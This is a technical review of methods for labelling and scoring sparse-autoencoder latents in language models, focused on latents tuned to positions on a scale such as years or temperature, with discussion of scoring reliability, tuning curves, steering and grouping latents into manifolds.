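The 1945 latent would probably pass easily. The four excerpts from its top decile would concern roughly 1943–47, and those from its lowest decile would concern the early 1920s or the late 1960s. In both cases the marks would be on dates or words connected with a period, so a marked verb in a recipe would stand out. Passing the latent would be fair, since it has a clear meaning. But the score is for the latent, and it doesn't show whether that meaning is a topic, a range or a position.

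A line-position latent would probably fail, because the marked words in all five excerpts would look unrelated to a judge that didn't count characters. An accuracy of 20% would then count as evidence that the latent has no interpretable meaning, even though it tracks position in the line.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a variant in which all five excerpts activate the latent, but the intruder comes from a different decile than the other four. If a latent were purely on or off, its deciles would look alike and the judge would have to guess. For a latent that represents an amount, they expected neighbouring deciles to be harder to tell apart than distant ones, and the difficulty to be the same in both directions.

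When four excerpts came from the highest decile and one from the lowest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the intruder 51% of the time. In the reverse arrangement, its accuracy was about 13%, which is below chance. The researchers found no clear evidence of "perfect" scalar latents, but concluded that they could rule out the idea that most latents are purely on or off with a single meaning.

The expectation of equal difficulty suits a latent that rises steadily with an amount, but not a bump-tuned one. Among four texts about 1945, one about 1922 is easy to pick out. But four texts from the lowest decile might be about 1921, 1922, 1968 and 1969, and a text about 1945 wouldn't stand out among them because it falls in the middle of their range. A bump-tuned latent would therefore produce much the same imbalance that Paulo and Belrose took as evidence against scalar latents.

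Their latents need not have been bump-tuned, because the results pool many latents, and the strongest examples of almost any latent resemble one another more than the weakest ones do. That would also make intruders easier to find among the strong examples. The test would be more informative on single latents with known tuning curves. For a bump, a researcher could keep texts from the two sides of the peak apart, because the same activation can correspond to 1936 or 1954.

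### How well the scores agree and repeat

If all the scores measured the same quality, the choice between them would matter less. In 2024, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues compared them on 800 labels for latents of Gemma 2 9B. They also asked people to rate how well labels matched particular texts, using 81 labels and about 700 texts. These are the rank correlations:

| Score | With simulation | With human ratings |
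|---|---|---|
| Simulation | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing and simulation agree because both depend mostly on finding the active token. Detection depends more on recognising the right kind of text. The researchers recommend using more than one score, and bump-tuned latents are a good reason to do so, because the same label can be excellent on one score and poor on another.

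The human ratings are weaker support than they may seem. The raters chose among four options, from "not related" to a full description of the active tokens, with "incomplete" in between. Someone who reads the label "World War II" beside a war text from 1945 cannot tell that the label is incomplete. Agreement between human and machine judges has the same limit. *C²R* (2026), which scores labels on 15 unseen samples per latent, found that GPT-5-mini matched human answers 97.3% of the time. Its judge applies labels much as people do, but people would also apply "World War II" confidently without noticing that it is incomplete.

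A high score doesn't require a properly trained SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values achieved a mean of 0.88 on an accuracy score of this type, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. The small gap makes such scores less useful for ranking SAEs. For individual labels, it mainly shows that 0.9 is a common score, so it is weak evidence that a label captures everything a latent does.

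Repeatability is the other requirement. Van der Ben and colleagues tested it with two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and roughly 250 latents per experiment. They varied one step of the pipeline at a time, using four collections of text, five random draws of examples, two explainers and three paraphrases of each label. They also compared three SAE designs as a reference point.

The researchers' main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means each latent keeps its score whatever the researchers change. They treat anything below 0.5 as poor. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

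| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Drawing a new random sample from the same text almost completely changed how the latents ranked on simulation and purity. One latent received nearly identical labels in all five draws, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 while its detection score stayed at 0.65. In Pythia, the draw accounted for at least half of the variance in simulation scores, and SAE design for less than 7%. Pipeline choices contributed more variance than SAE design for every score in both models.

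Some of the low figures for detection do not necessarily indicate large measurement error. With ten positives and ten negatives per latent, one text changes the score by 0.05. In the random-draw experiment on Pythia, the averages were only about 0.61 to 0.63, and the spread between latents was also about 0.05. If latents hardly differ in score, the intraclass correlation will be low even when the measurement error is modest. Score changes between text collections can also reflect real specialisation, since a latent for legal language will behave differently on computer code. Neither explanation accounts for the simulation results under random draws, where the average across all latents varied between −0.12 and 0.52.

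Errors of this size far exceed the 0.06 gap between a perfect graded description and the best flat window. They could also hide the much larger gap between a graded description and "the 1940s" if a researcher scored the two labels on different draws of texts. Scoring both on the same texts should help a great deal. In the last row of the table, the latent and texts were fixed and only the wording changed. Simulation and detection scores were very steady there, but fuzzing scores were not, so a difference in fuzzing scores between a category label and a position label might come only from phrasing.

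No published study appears to have scored a position label and a category label for the same latent on the same texts. Existing experiments vary the examples, the explainer, the wording and the SAE, but not whether a label names a scale. Simulation on texts from the whole activation range would be the most suitable standard score for this comparison, because it is the only one in which the scorer predicts how strongly a latent responds as well as when.

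## Tests that tell a category from a position on a scale

Detection scoring fails on bump-tuned latents mainly because of the texts in the test, so researchers can fix much of the problem by changing the texts and keeping the scorer's task the same. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, uses a typical test set. For each latent, it mixes ten random passages with two of the most strongly activating ones and two more drawn with probability proportional to their activation. The score is the share of these 14 passages that the scorer classifies correctly.

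The constructed latent peaks at 1945 with a width of 8 years. If the scorer again applies every label without mistakes, it gets all 14 passages right with the label "twentieth-century years". With "World War II", it averages 0.88 if the strongest passages all concern the war and so do half of the other texts about 1939–45. Even rejecting every passage would score 0.71. The war label can lose points only on the two passages drawn in proportion to activation, because only those are likely to come from either side of the peak.

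### Better test texts

Drawing the positives from the whole activation range would help, as would including near misses among the negatives. Near misses are texts that resemble those that activate the latent but don't activate it. For the 1945 latent, these could be texts about 1900–20 and 1970–99, the years of the twentieth century to which it doesn't respond.

The table shows how this affects five labels. The detection columns give balanced accuracy with positives from every year between 1921 and 1969. The last column gives the simulation score on one text per year from 1900 to 1999.

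| Label | Detection, random negatives | Detection, near-miss negatives | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1940s | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 1934–56 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 1921–69 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| The twentieth century | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Active from 1921 to 1969, strongest at 1945, half strength by 1936 and 1954 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Near misses cut the detection score of "the twentieth century" from perfect to chance, while the position label keeps its 1.0. (In simulation, the century label leads to the same prediction for every text, so the correlation is undefined and the table counts it as 0.) But "1921–69" also keeps a perfect detection score, although it mentions no peak. No choice of texts can fix this, because a yes-or-no prediction can't distinguish a peak from a plateau over the same years. Simulation can distinguish them, and so can a test in which the scorer picks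 which of two activating texts has the higher activation, since the label "1921–69" would give it no basis for choosing.

How the positive examples are spread over the activation range also matters. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on an image-recognition network and looked at examples from ten equal intervals between zero and each latent's highest activation. For the 1945 latent, eight such intervals cover the years 1928–41 and 1949–62, so 80% of the examples would come from these flanks, where the activation is most informative about the year. Sampling equally from each quartile would take 57% from the flanks.

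Near misses are harder to choose, because a researcher has to suspect that the year matters before looking for texts about 1985. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, published in November 2026, avoids this guess by collecting, for each latent, up to 50 passages on which that latent is inactive but another with a similar decoder direction is active. This should work well for tiling, since neighbours on a curve have similar directions. A latent that peaks at 1975 would supply texts about 1975 as near misses for the 1945 latent.

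The experiment covered eight language models, with 100 randomly chosen latents from one SAE for each. Positive examples came from all four quartiles of activation, and two open models alternated as explainer and scorer. With Qwen as the explainer, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.79 against random negatives and 0.68 against the harder ones. The score fell for all eight models, whichever of the two explainers wrote the labels. Labels for Gemma-2-9B scored clearly higher than those for GPT-2 against random text (0.833 versus 0.753), but about the same against the harder negatives (0.675 versus 0.677).

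Much of an ordinary detection score therefore seems to come from rejecting unrelated text. The drop doesn't measure how many labels omit a scale, because any label that is too broad would lose points, and a latent with a similar direction may represent a related topic instead of a neighbouring value. Running the same test on latents with known tuning curves, such as T-Tech's, would be more informative.

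Adding explainers is a less promising fix. Kim and colleagues treat agreement among three explainers as a sign that a label is reliable, and they add three different scores because they recognise that the explainers may share biases. But three explainers given the same passages about 1945 would probably all label the latent as being about the war, as would repeated runs of one explainer.

### Varying only the value

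Even good scoring only tests a label that an explainer has already proposed. It is more direct to measure the latent's tuning curve first and write the label from it. A researcher can do this with a fixed template, as Bhalla and colleagues did for several variables. For example, the researcher could fill in "The wedding took place in {year}" with every year from 1800 to 2020 and record the latent's activation at the same token each time.

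One template isn't enough, because the number 1945 could weakly activate a war latent even in a sentence about a wedding. Varying the year and the topic independently separates their effects.

| Text about | Latent tuned to 1945 | Latent for the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| A battle in 1945 | 1.00 | strongly active |
| A wedding in 1945 | 1.00 | silent or weakly active |
| A wedding in 1955 | 0.46 | silent |
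| A battle in 1815 | 0 | silent or weakly active |

The 1955 wedding is the most useful of these texts because nothing in it suggests the war, but the tuned latent should still reach almost half its maximum.

This approach predates SAEs for language models. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes neurons in an image-recognition network that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. They often respond at the edge of an object, but they also respond where the pattern changes without an edge, so "boundary detector" would be a plausible but wrong label. The researchers generated artificial images with such patterns to plot how the neurons' responses depend on the patterns.

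The closest precedent is a family of neurons in the network InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found in *Curve Detectors* that many of the images that most strongly activated one of these neurons showed clocks. Those images alone might have led someone to conclude that the neuron detects clocks. But many of the images that activated it less strongly contained curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle, which suggested that it responds to curves.

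To measure the effect of orientation, the researchers rotated natural images and recorded each neuron's response. The response formed a roughly Gaussian bump around the neuron's preferred orientation. As one neuron's response fell, another's rose, and together the neurons covered all orientations. The researchers then drew their own curves, which let them vary orientation and radius separately and confirm that colour made little difference.

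Because the neurons tolerate such a wide range of radii, the researchers also tested whether they might respond to any shape with the right orientation. They drew sharp angles and gradually rounded them into curves, and the responses grew stronger as the shapes became rounder. For a year latent, the equivalent near miss would be a number that isn't a date, as in "the trail is 1945 metres long". A latent that responds fully to this sentence tracks the number, and "years near 1945" would be the wrong label even if its centre and width were right.

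Artificial stimuli can take a network outside its normal range. Some drawn curves produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average for natural images, and barely visible changes to a curve could alter the response greatly. Template sentences are closer to ordinary text than line drawings are to photographs, but it would still be sensible to check a few points of the tuning curve on natural passages.

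Gorton applied the same drawn curves to SAE latents. Some latents closely matched known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations for which no neuron had been found. One neuron responded to curves at two very different orientations. The SAE mainly split it into three latents, two with one preferred orientation each and a third that responded to both. In SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty, this third latent's highest activation was lower. A sweep limited to orientations near the strongest examples may miss a second peak, so it should cover the whole scale.

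*Curve Circuits* (2021) sets a higher standard of evidence. It built artificial curve neurons by hand, based on an understanding of the real ones, and found that the two sets responded similarly to drawn curves across a range of orientations and radii. A researcher can make a modest version of this comparison with a complete position label, by plotting the response curve defined by its centre and width over the measured one to see where they differ.

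### When a selective latent is evidence of a scale

Measured curves are rarely clean Gaussians, so researchers need a rule for classifying them. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined several ordered variables in the open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Like T-Tech, they ranked latents by how much their mean activation varies with the value, then kept the top 20 for each variable. They call a latent selective if its peak exceeds three times its mean over all values, and monotonic if its curve rises or falls more or less throughout.

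These are the numbers of selective and monotonic latents among the 20, at the layer with the most selective ones:

| Variable | Range | Gemma-2-2B: selective, monotonic | Gemma-2-9B: selective, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 0–10 | 15, 4 | 9, 5 |
| Indentation of Python code | 0–5 | 7, 4 | 8, 4 |
| Row of a table | 0–14 | 8, 2 | 10, 1 |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten | 0–8 | 12, 0 | 10, 0 |

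Latents tiled bracket depth most cleanly. In Gemma-2-2B, one latent responds sharply at depth 0, another rises steadily with depth, and others peak at particular depths. Numeric size has almost as many selective latents as bracket depth in the smaller model and slightly more in the larger one, but their curves are erratic. Bassi and Tomar conclude that the SAE doesn't divide numeric size among an orderly family of latents, even though a linear regression on the activations can partly recover it, with an R² of about 0.54 on new examples in Gemma-2-2B.

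The criterion passes erratic curves because it takes no account of order. Suppose a latent's mean activations at nine successive values are

0, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0

The peak is 4.1 times the mean, so the latent is selective, and it has a clear bump. Now put the same numbers in a different order:

0.5, 0, 0.1, 0, 1, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.5

The peak is still 4.1 times the mean, but a label that gives one centre and one width would be useless. Ranking latents by variance has the same problem, since shuffling the values doesn't change the variance.

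The result also depends on the range of years tested. The 1945 latent's peak is 5.0 times its mean over 1900–99 but only 2.4 times its mean over 1921–69, so it passes only on the wider range. A latent with a plateau over the nineteenth century would also pass over a range of a thousand years, although it has no single peak.

A test for monotonic curves misses latents that peak in the middle of the scale, so a perfectly tiled variable could have no monotonic latents. For numeric size, the evidence against tiling is the erratic shape of the curves, not the zeros in the table.

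A better criterion has to depend on the order of the values. One simple measure adds up the absolute changes between neighbouring values. If a curve has a single peak, the sum is

2 × maximum − first value − last value

Dividing the measured sum by this quantity gives 1 for the ordered example above and 3.4 for the shuffled one. Plateaus and steady rises also give 1, so the ratio tests only whether the response follows the scale in an orderly way. Telling these shapes apart requires looking at the curve itself. With few texts per value, noise will push the ratio above 1 even for a true bump.

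The number of values determines how much an orderly curve proves. If n different activations were assigned to n values at random, the chance of getting a curve with at most one peak would be

2^(n−1) / n!

If a latent's average activations were randomly ordered, the chance of a single peak would be 0.07% for nine values but 4% for six. A single peak over the six levels of indentation is weak evidence of an ordered scale, especially if the researcher looked at 20 latents to find it.

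Some of the disorder in numeric size may also come from the test texts. Bassi and Tomar took their numbers from ordinary web text and grouped them by powers of ten, so the group from 1,000 to 9,999 includes nearly every year a web page is likely to mention. A latent for dates could peak in that group and a latent for populations in a larger one, even if neither had much to do with magnitude. Putting numbers of different sizes into a fixed template would show how much of the disorder remains when the topic stays the same.

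The bracket result is also weaker evidence than the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the latents have orderly average curves. A classifier trained to read the depth from the activations was at least 99% accurate on its training examples but only 53–57% accurate on new ones, probably because it relied on which bracket characters tend to appear at which depth. In Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 is also distinct from the other depths, and the average activations for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction.

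### Scales read into categories

The opposite mistake is to write a position label for a latent that marks a category. Latent 9213, which responds sharply at bracket depth 0, was among the top 20 for more than one of the tasks, as were three others. In each case they responded mainly to the value zero. Bassi and Tomar describe all four as latents for the beginning of a structure. A researcher who had tested only brackets could easily have labelled latent 9213 "bracket depth near 0".

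Averaging can also make a latent for a category look as if it marks a position on a scale, as in the earlier example of a trench warfare latent whose mean activation peaks around 1916. Activations on individual texts can distinguish the two cases. Where the mean is 0.5, a graded latent activates at about 0.5 on each text, while an on-or-off latent activates at 1 on half the texts and 0 on the rest.

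A researcher can rescale the activations so that the maximum is 1, then measure their variance across texts at the same position on the scale. If the latent is purely on or off and its mean activation across those texts is m, the variance will be m(1 − m). A ratio of measured variance to m(1 − m) near 1 suggests a category with blurred edges, and a ratio near 0 suggests a graded response.

The largest test of apparent scales in this area concerns historical dates. Earlier work had shown that a linear regression on a language model's activations can predict from a name alone when that person died, which looks like evidence for an internal timeline. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with word embeddings, fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to occur near each other. On several thousand historical figures left out of the training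 data, the embeddings reached an R² of about 0.5, compared with 0.78 for Llama-2-7B.

Most of this success came from placing people in roughly the right century. The dates span nearly 2,800 years, so 99.6% of their variance lies between centuries, and a predictor given only the century would have an R² of almost 1. Within a century, the correlation between predicted and actual dates was at most 0.12 for both the embeddings and the language models. Replacing each of Llama's predictions with the average prediction for the person's true century raised its R² from 0.78 to 0.94.

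When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that could linearly predict the century, the regression could no longer predict the dates (R² of about 0). Leaving whole periods out of the training data also made predictions much less accurate, with Llama's R² falling to 0.19. If the regression had found an accurate timeline, it should have predicted dates in a missing middle period better than this.

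These results show that a good prediction over a long scale is weak evidence for fine order along it, but they don't rule out year latents. The input was only a name, so the date had to come from what the models learned in training, and poor order within a century may mean that they hadn't learned it precisely. A sentence that states the year supplies the value directly. The study also didn't examine individual latents, and Llama-2-7B is an old and fairly small model.

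The same within-group comparison works for a latent. If the 1945 latent tracks the year, its activation should fall from 0.82 for texts about 1950 to 0.22 for texts about 1959, whereas a latent for the postwar years should stay level throughout the decade. Barenholtz also recommends items whose date differs from what the surrounding words suggest, and the wedding in 1955 is one.

Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) go further in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, arguing that a continuous variable can have discrete latents. They trained an SAE with 512 latents on a model that compresses and rebuilds 3D objects. Three coordinates are enough to locate a point, but most of the latents responded to position in stripes along one axis. Each tended to be either present or absent rather than changing gradually along the axis.

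Miao and colleagues then removed latents a little at a time, in 848,000 separate trials on 53,000 objects. The error in the rebuilt object usually changed little at first, then rose quickly and levelled off. The rise was sharper for the latents that mattered most. Removing one latent made parts of an object vanish and reappear elsewhere instead of sliding along the axis. Replacing it with another latent for the same axis put the parts in a different region.

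For such latents, a label that describes a centre and a gradual fall-off would overstate what the activation reveals. But the evidence for discreteness mostly concerns how the model responds when a latent fades, not how the latent's activation depends on position. Activation that rises and falls smoothly with position could produce the same jumps if the model needs several neighbouring latents to indicate the same position. The model also receives each coordinate already spread over several numbers, which may contribute to the stripes. Plotting activation against position across the edge of a stripe would help show whether activation changes abruptly or gradually.

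Even if the stripes have hard edges, "category" isn't quite the right word for them, because regions of an axis still have neighbours and an order. The label for a region should name the axis and both ends of the region. The finding that the stripes are discrete affects the last part of a position label, which describes how the response falls off, more than it affects the need to name the variable.

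### Steering at several strengths

Tuning curves describe when a latent is active but not what the model does with it. To find out, researchers can add a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activations while it writes, which is called steering:

h′ = h + c·d

Here h is the original activation, d is the latent's direction scaled to length 1, and c is the steering strength. Researchers often check a label by steering at one typical strength and reading the result.

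Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tried a range of steering strengths. One latent in the small open model Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because its strongest examples contained statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model eight questions about its identity and collected 12 answers to each question at every strength.

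| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

If the label described the latent's effect, strengthening the latent should have preserved the disclaimers or added more. Instead, the model at +500 wrote about being deep in contemplation. Most of these answers also became repetitive, and only 12 of 96 passed a check for varied wording, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Because of this repetition, the case is suggestive but not conclusive.

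A latent in Gemma-2-2B gave a clearer result. Its label also described AI disclaimers, as well as comparisons to humans. At a strength of −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, while answers written in a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text remained as varied as before. The label, which was based on the strongest examples, did not describe this second, coherent effect of the same direction.

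The researchers also found reasons to be cautious in interpreting such curves. The effect of one Qwen latent, labelled for humans creating art, rose steadily with steering strength, then fell slightly at the end. For another, labelled for metaphysical questions, the measured effect rose and then fell, but at the highest strength 88.9% of the answers were loops or nonsense. A planned search through 50 Qwen latents found no other clear switch, partly because strong steering damaged the model's writing too much to tell. These results are not enough to estimate how often labels fail at other strengths.

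None of these latents had a measured bump over a continuous variable. A rise and fall across steering strengths also differs from a rise and fall across years, because strength isn't a position on the scale. For example, a point at 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1 can be steered by adding the direction of a latent centred on 90 degrees. A strength of 1 moves the point to 45 degrees and increases its distance from the centre to 1.41. A strength of 3 moves it to 72 degrees but increases that distance to 3.16, far from anything the model normally produces.

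In this idealised picture, steering with the 1945 latent would pull the model towards 1945 but never past it, and high strengths would damage the text before revealing anything more about the scale. Moderate steering could still distinguish the two labels. A researcher could steer the model as it completes "The wedding took place in" and record the probability of every year. If the latent acts as a position, years near 1945 should gain the most probability, and 1950 should gain more than 1960. If it acts as a war latent, the gain should be concentrated in the war years, and words about the war should also become more likely in sentences with no date to fill in.

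## Labelling a group of latents as one variable

Measured tuning curves improve the label of each latent, but separate labels still don't show which latents cover the same variable. A group label would solve this by identifying the latents that cover one variable, naming the variable once, and listing each latent's peak and width. In a study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers did much the same by hand for ten character-count latents. Doing this for a whole dictionary requires ways to find the groups and name them.

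### What an entry would contain

Here is an invented entry for five temperature latents. The variable is the outdoor air temperature that a text describes, tested from −20 to 45 °C. The last column gives the kind of label an explainer might write for each latent on its own.

| Latent | Peak | Half strength by | Possible label on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 or lower | −9 | Blizzards and winter storms |
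| B | 0 | −8 and 8 | Icy roads |
| C | 12 | 5 and 19 | Gardening in spring |
| D | 24 | 17 and 31 | Beach holidays |
| E | 37 | 29 and 45 | Heatwaves and wildfires |

The entry should state that latent A has no measured lower limit because the test stopped at −20. For the other latents, the entry gives enough information to predict activations. If the curves are Gaussian, a report of a football match played at 15 degrees should bring C to 88% of its maximum, D to 32% and B to 9%. A reader could not predict from the last column alone that the gardening and beach latents would both be active on a football report.

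The entry for a year latent that responds to every year ending in 7 needs a period as well as a peak. Two latents can also share a peak but differ in a second variable, as some of the character-count latents do with line width. One more line in the entry can record the period or the second variable, if someone has measured it.

### Grouping latents by direction

The simplest way to look for a group is to compare decoder directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) clustered the directions by cosine similarity. They expected this to put all the latents that tile a circle into one cluster, since each points in nearly the same direction as its neighbours. For each cluster, they rebuilt the model's activations from that cluster's latents alone and examined the shape the points formed.

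In the small model GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 of the clusters by hand. Three showed clear circles, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. They also tried to automate the search by scoring each cluster. A cluster scores well if no rotation of the axes splits its points into two independent quantities, and if there is no direction along which most of the points have nearly the same value. The days ranked 9th out of 1,000, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the two criteria differently dropped the months to 105th, so the score can narrow the search, but people still have to inspect the clusters by hand.

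For Mistral 7B, with 65,536 latents, they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each group that stayed connected as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the 2,700 clusters and found the days and months again, but nothing else obviously of this kind. The circles also held some extra members. A representation of "winter" lay between December and January, and one of "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, so an entry called "days of the week" would also need to list the weekend.

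The result depends on the cutoff. Engels and colleagues found that the cluster of days was absorbed into one giant cluster at a lower cutoff and broke apart at a higher one. No single cutoff is likely to suit every variable, because similarity depends on how densely the latents cover the curve. If n latents sit evenly around a circle, neighbours have a similarity of cos(360°/n), which is 0.81 for ten latents and 0.31 for five. A cutoff of 0.5 would keep the ten latents together but separate the five.

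There is good evidence that the model uses a circle found this way. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Engels and colleagues changed the position on the circle at the day's token and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the answer for the new day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the circle from the clustered latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to these prompts (an average score gap of −2.01, against −2.58, where lower is better). At layer 6, the circle from the latents scored −2.32 and the layer-8 fit scored 0.03, so the group captured something that the prompts alone did not reveal.

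They don't know why they found so few groups. They may have failed to interpret some clusters, the shapes may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many.

### Grouping latents by when they are active

Latents at opposite ends of a scale can point in quite different directions, which is a reason to look at when they are active instead. Bhalla and colleagues reduce each latent to a switch, with s_i = 1 if latent i is active on a token and −1 if it is silent. They then fit an Ising model, a formula that physicists first used for magnets:

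p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

The term h_i accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling J_ij measures the direct link between latents i and j after controlling for all the others. It is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if each tends to be inactive when the other is active.

Latents that tile a scale exclude each other because a text usually gives one value at a time. A passage about a 37-degree afternoon activates latent E in the constructed entry and leaves A and B silent. Neighbours are different. C and D both respond at 18 degrees, so their coupling may well be positive. For a pair of latents on their own, the formula reduces to

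J = ¼ ln [p(both) p(neither) / (p(only first) p(only second))]

Suppose each latent is active on 1% of tokens. J is 1.32 if they are active together on half of those tokens, and −0.58 if they are active together a tenth as often as chance predicts.

Exclusion is harder to detect for rare latents. Two unrelated latents that are each active on 0.1% of tokens would both be active on about one token in a million, so finding no overlap in a million tokens is almost no evidence that they exclude each other. Many latents for years or temperatures are probably at least that rare, so the fit would require a great deal of text to distinguish real exclusion from chance.

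Bhalla and colleagues cluster the latents by the absolute value of J, because a strong coupling of either sign suggests a shared variable. They then check that a few dimensions account for most of the variation in a group's activations. The signs of the couplings help to describe the group, since they are nearly all positive in compact capture, nearly all negative in shattering, and mixed in dilution. Bhalla and colleagues say that mixed groups do not form well-defined clusters, which is a difficulty for the method because they describe current SAEs as showing dilution.

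They compared five measures of similarity between latents:

- the cosine similarity of decoder directions
- the probability that one latent is active given that the other is
- the correlation between the sizes of their activations
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents coincide with how often they would by chance
- the Ising coupling

Ising couplings and the conditional probability of being active together separated the groups most cleanly. Decoder similarity and correlation failed to recover them.

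This is weak evidence for preferring one measure over another. The test used three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) with three latents each, which gives only nine pairs that belonged together, and the judgement rests on whether blocks stand out in a plot. The choice of latents may also have put decoder similarity at a disadvantage. To test for compact capture, Bhalla and colleagues selected latents one at a time, which favours directions that differ from one another. If they picked these nine the same way, that could explain why the directions looked unrelated. It would also help reconcile the result with the circles that Engels and colleagues found from directions alone.

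Conditional probability is high only for latents that are often active together, so its success means that the latents in each of these groups must have overlapped a good deal. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about groups whose members exclude each other, the case the Ising model was supposed to help with.

Bhalla and colleagues then applied the method without supervision to an SAE for Llama 3.1-8B with 32,768 latents. Temperature, colours and political bias each emerged as a separate group. These are three of the nine variables in the study, and the paper doesn't report whether the other six did. The method also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks epistemic uncertainty in scientific text, from precise measurements to rough and error-prone ones. This group is the best argument for unsupervised grouping, because researchers would have written a template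 for that scale only if they already suspected it existed. An explainer labelling each latent separately might well have produced labels such as "laboratory methods" and "statistical error".

They call grouping after the fact "a workaround, not a solution", because latents with mixed tuning blur the pattern of joint activity. Latents for related topics can also end up in the group, a risk that the Ising fit reduces but can't remove. For example, a latent for snow shovels is active on much the same texts as latent A. If it were given the group's label, "outdoor temperature, peak −12", it would be mislabelled, an error that labelling it separately would have avoided. Each candidate therefore needs its own tuning curve before it is listed in the entry.

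### A ring with nothing between the days

An ordered group of latents doesn't necessarily represent a continuous variable. Engels and colleagues reported that phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" move the activation slightly towards Monday, and "very late" towards Wednesday, which suggests that the weekday circle might represent time within the day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* and concluded that the circle behaves more like seven separate states.

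They reproduced the small shifts in Llama 3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. They then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the day's activation halfway towards the next or previous day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but off the circle.

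Uncertainty about the day doesn't put activations in the gaps between days either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved inwards along one day's spoke as the odds became more even, and then outwards along the other's. In natural web text, the context shifted all seven days together and left their arrangement nearly unchanged. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle at an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The output changed more smoothly when they did this at a late layer, which may explain why earlier steering experiments suggested continuity.

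It would be a mistake to carry this over to temperature or years.

 

Weekdays have only seven values, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous variables such as colour to future work. They also note that the low sensitivity near each day partly reflects the scores of the weekday tokens. But the result still affects the format of an entry, because "Peaks at Wednesday, half strength by Tuesday and Thursday" implies values between the days that the model may not have. For a variable with a few ordered values, the entry should list the latent's mean activation at each value and leave out the width of the peak.

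### Units larger than a latent

Grouping would be unnecessary if the dictionary didn't split variables in the first place. Block-sparse featurizers, a family that also includes the multi-direction units tested on synthetic features earlier, try to achieve this by making the unit a block of several directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, write the reconstruction as

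x̂ = Σ_g z_g D_g

where D_g holds the directions of block g and z_g is a short list of coordinates. Only a few blocks may be active at once, and in two of the three versions the blocks with the largest norms ‖z_g‖ win. Within an active block, the coordinates can take any values, including negative ones.

A block's norm measures how strongly the concept is present, and its coordinates give the position within the concept. A group label likewise has two parts, a name for the block and a map of the positions within it. The map's axes are arbitrary, because rotating the block's directions changes the coordinates but not the reconstruction. To fix them, Fel and colleagues use the axes along which the block's contributions vary most.

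This could also change which examples an explainer is given. On a circle centred on zero, the norm is the same at every angle, so the examples with the largest norms would come from the whole circle rather than from one value. This would remove the truncation that produces labels like "World War II", but only if the shape is centred. On a curve that runs further from zero at one end, the examples with the largest norms would again come from one stretch of the scale.

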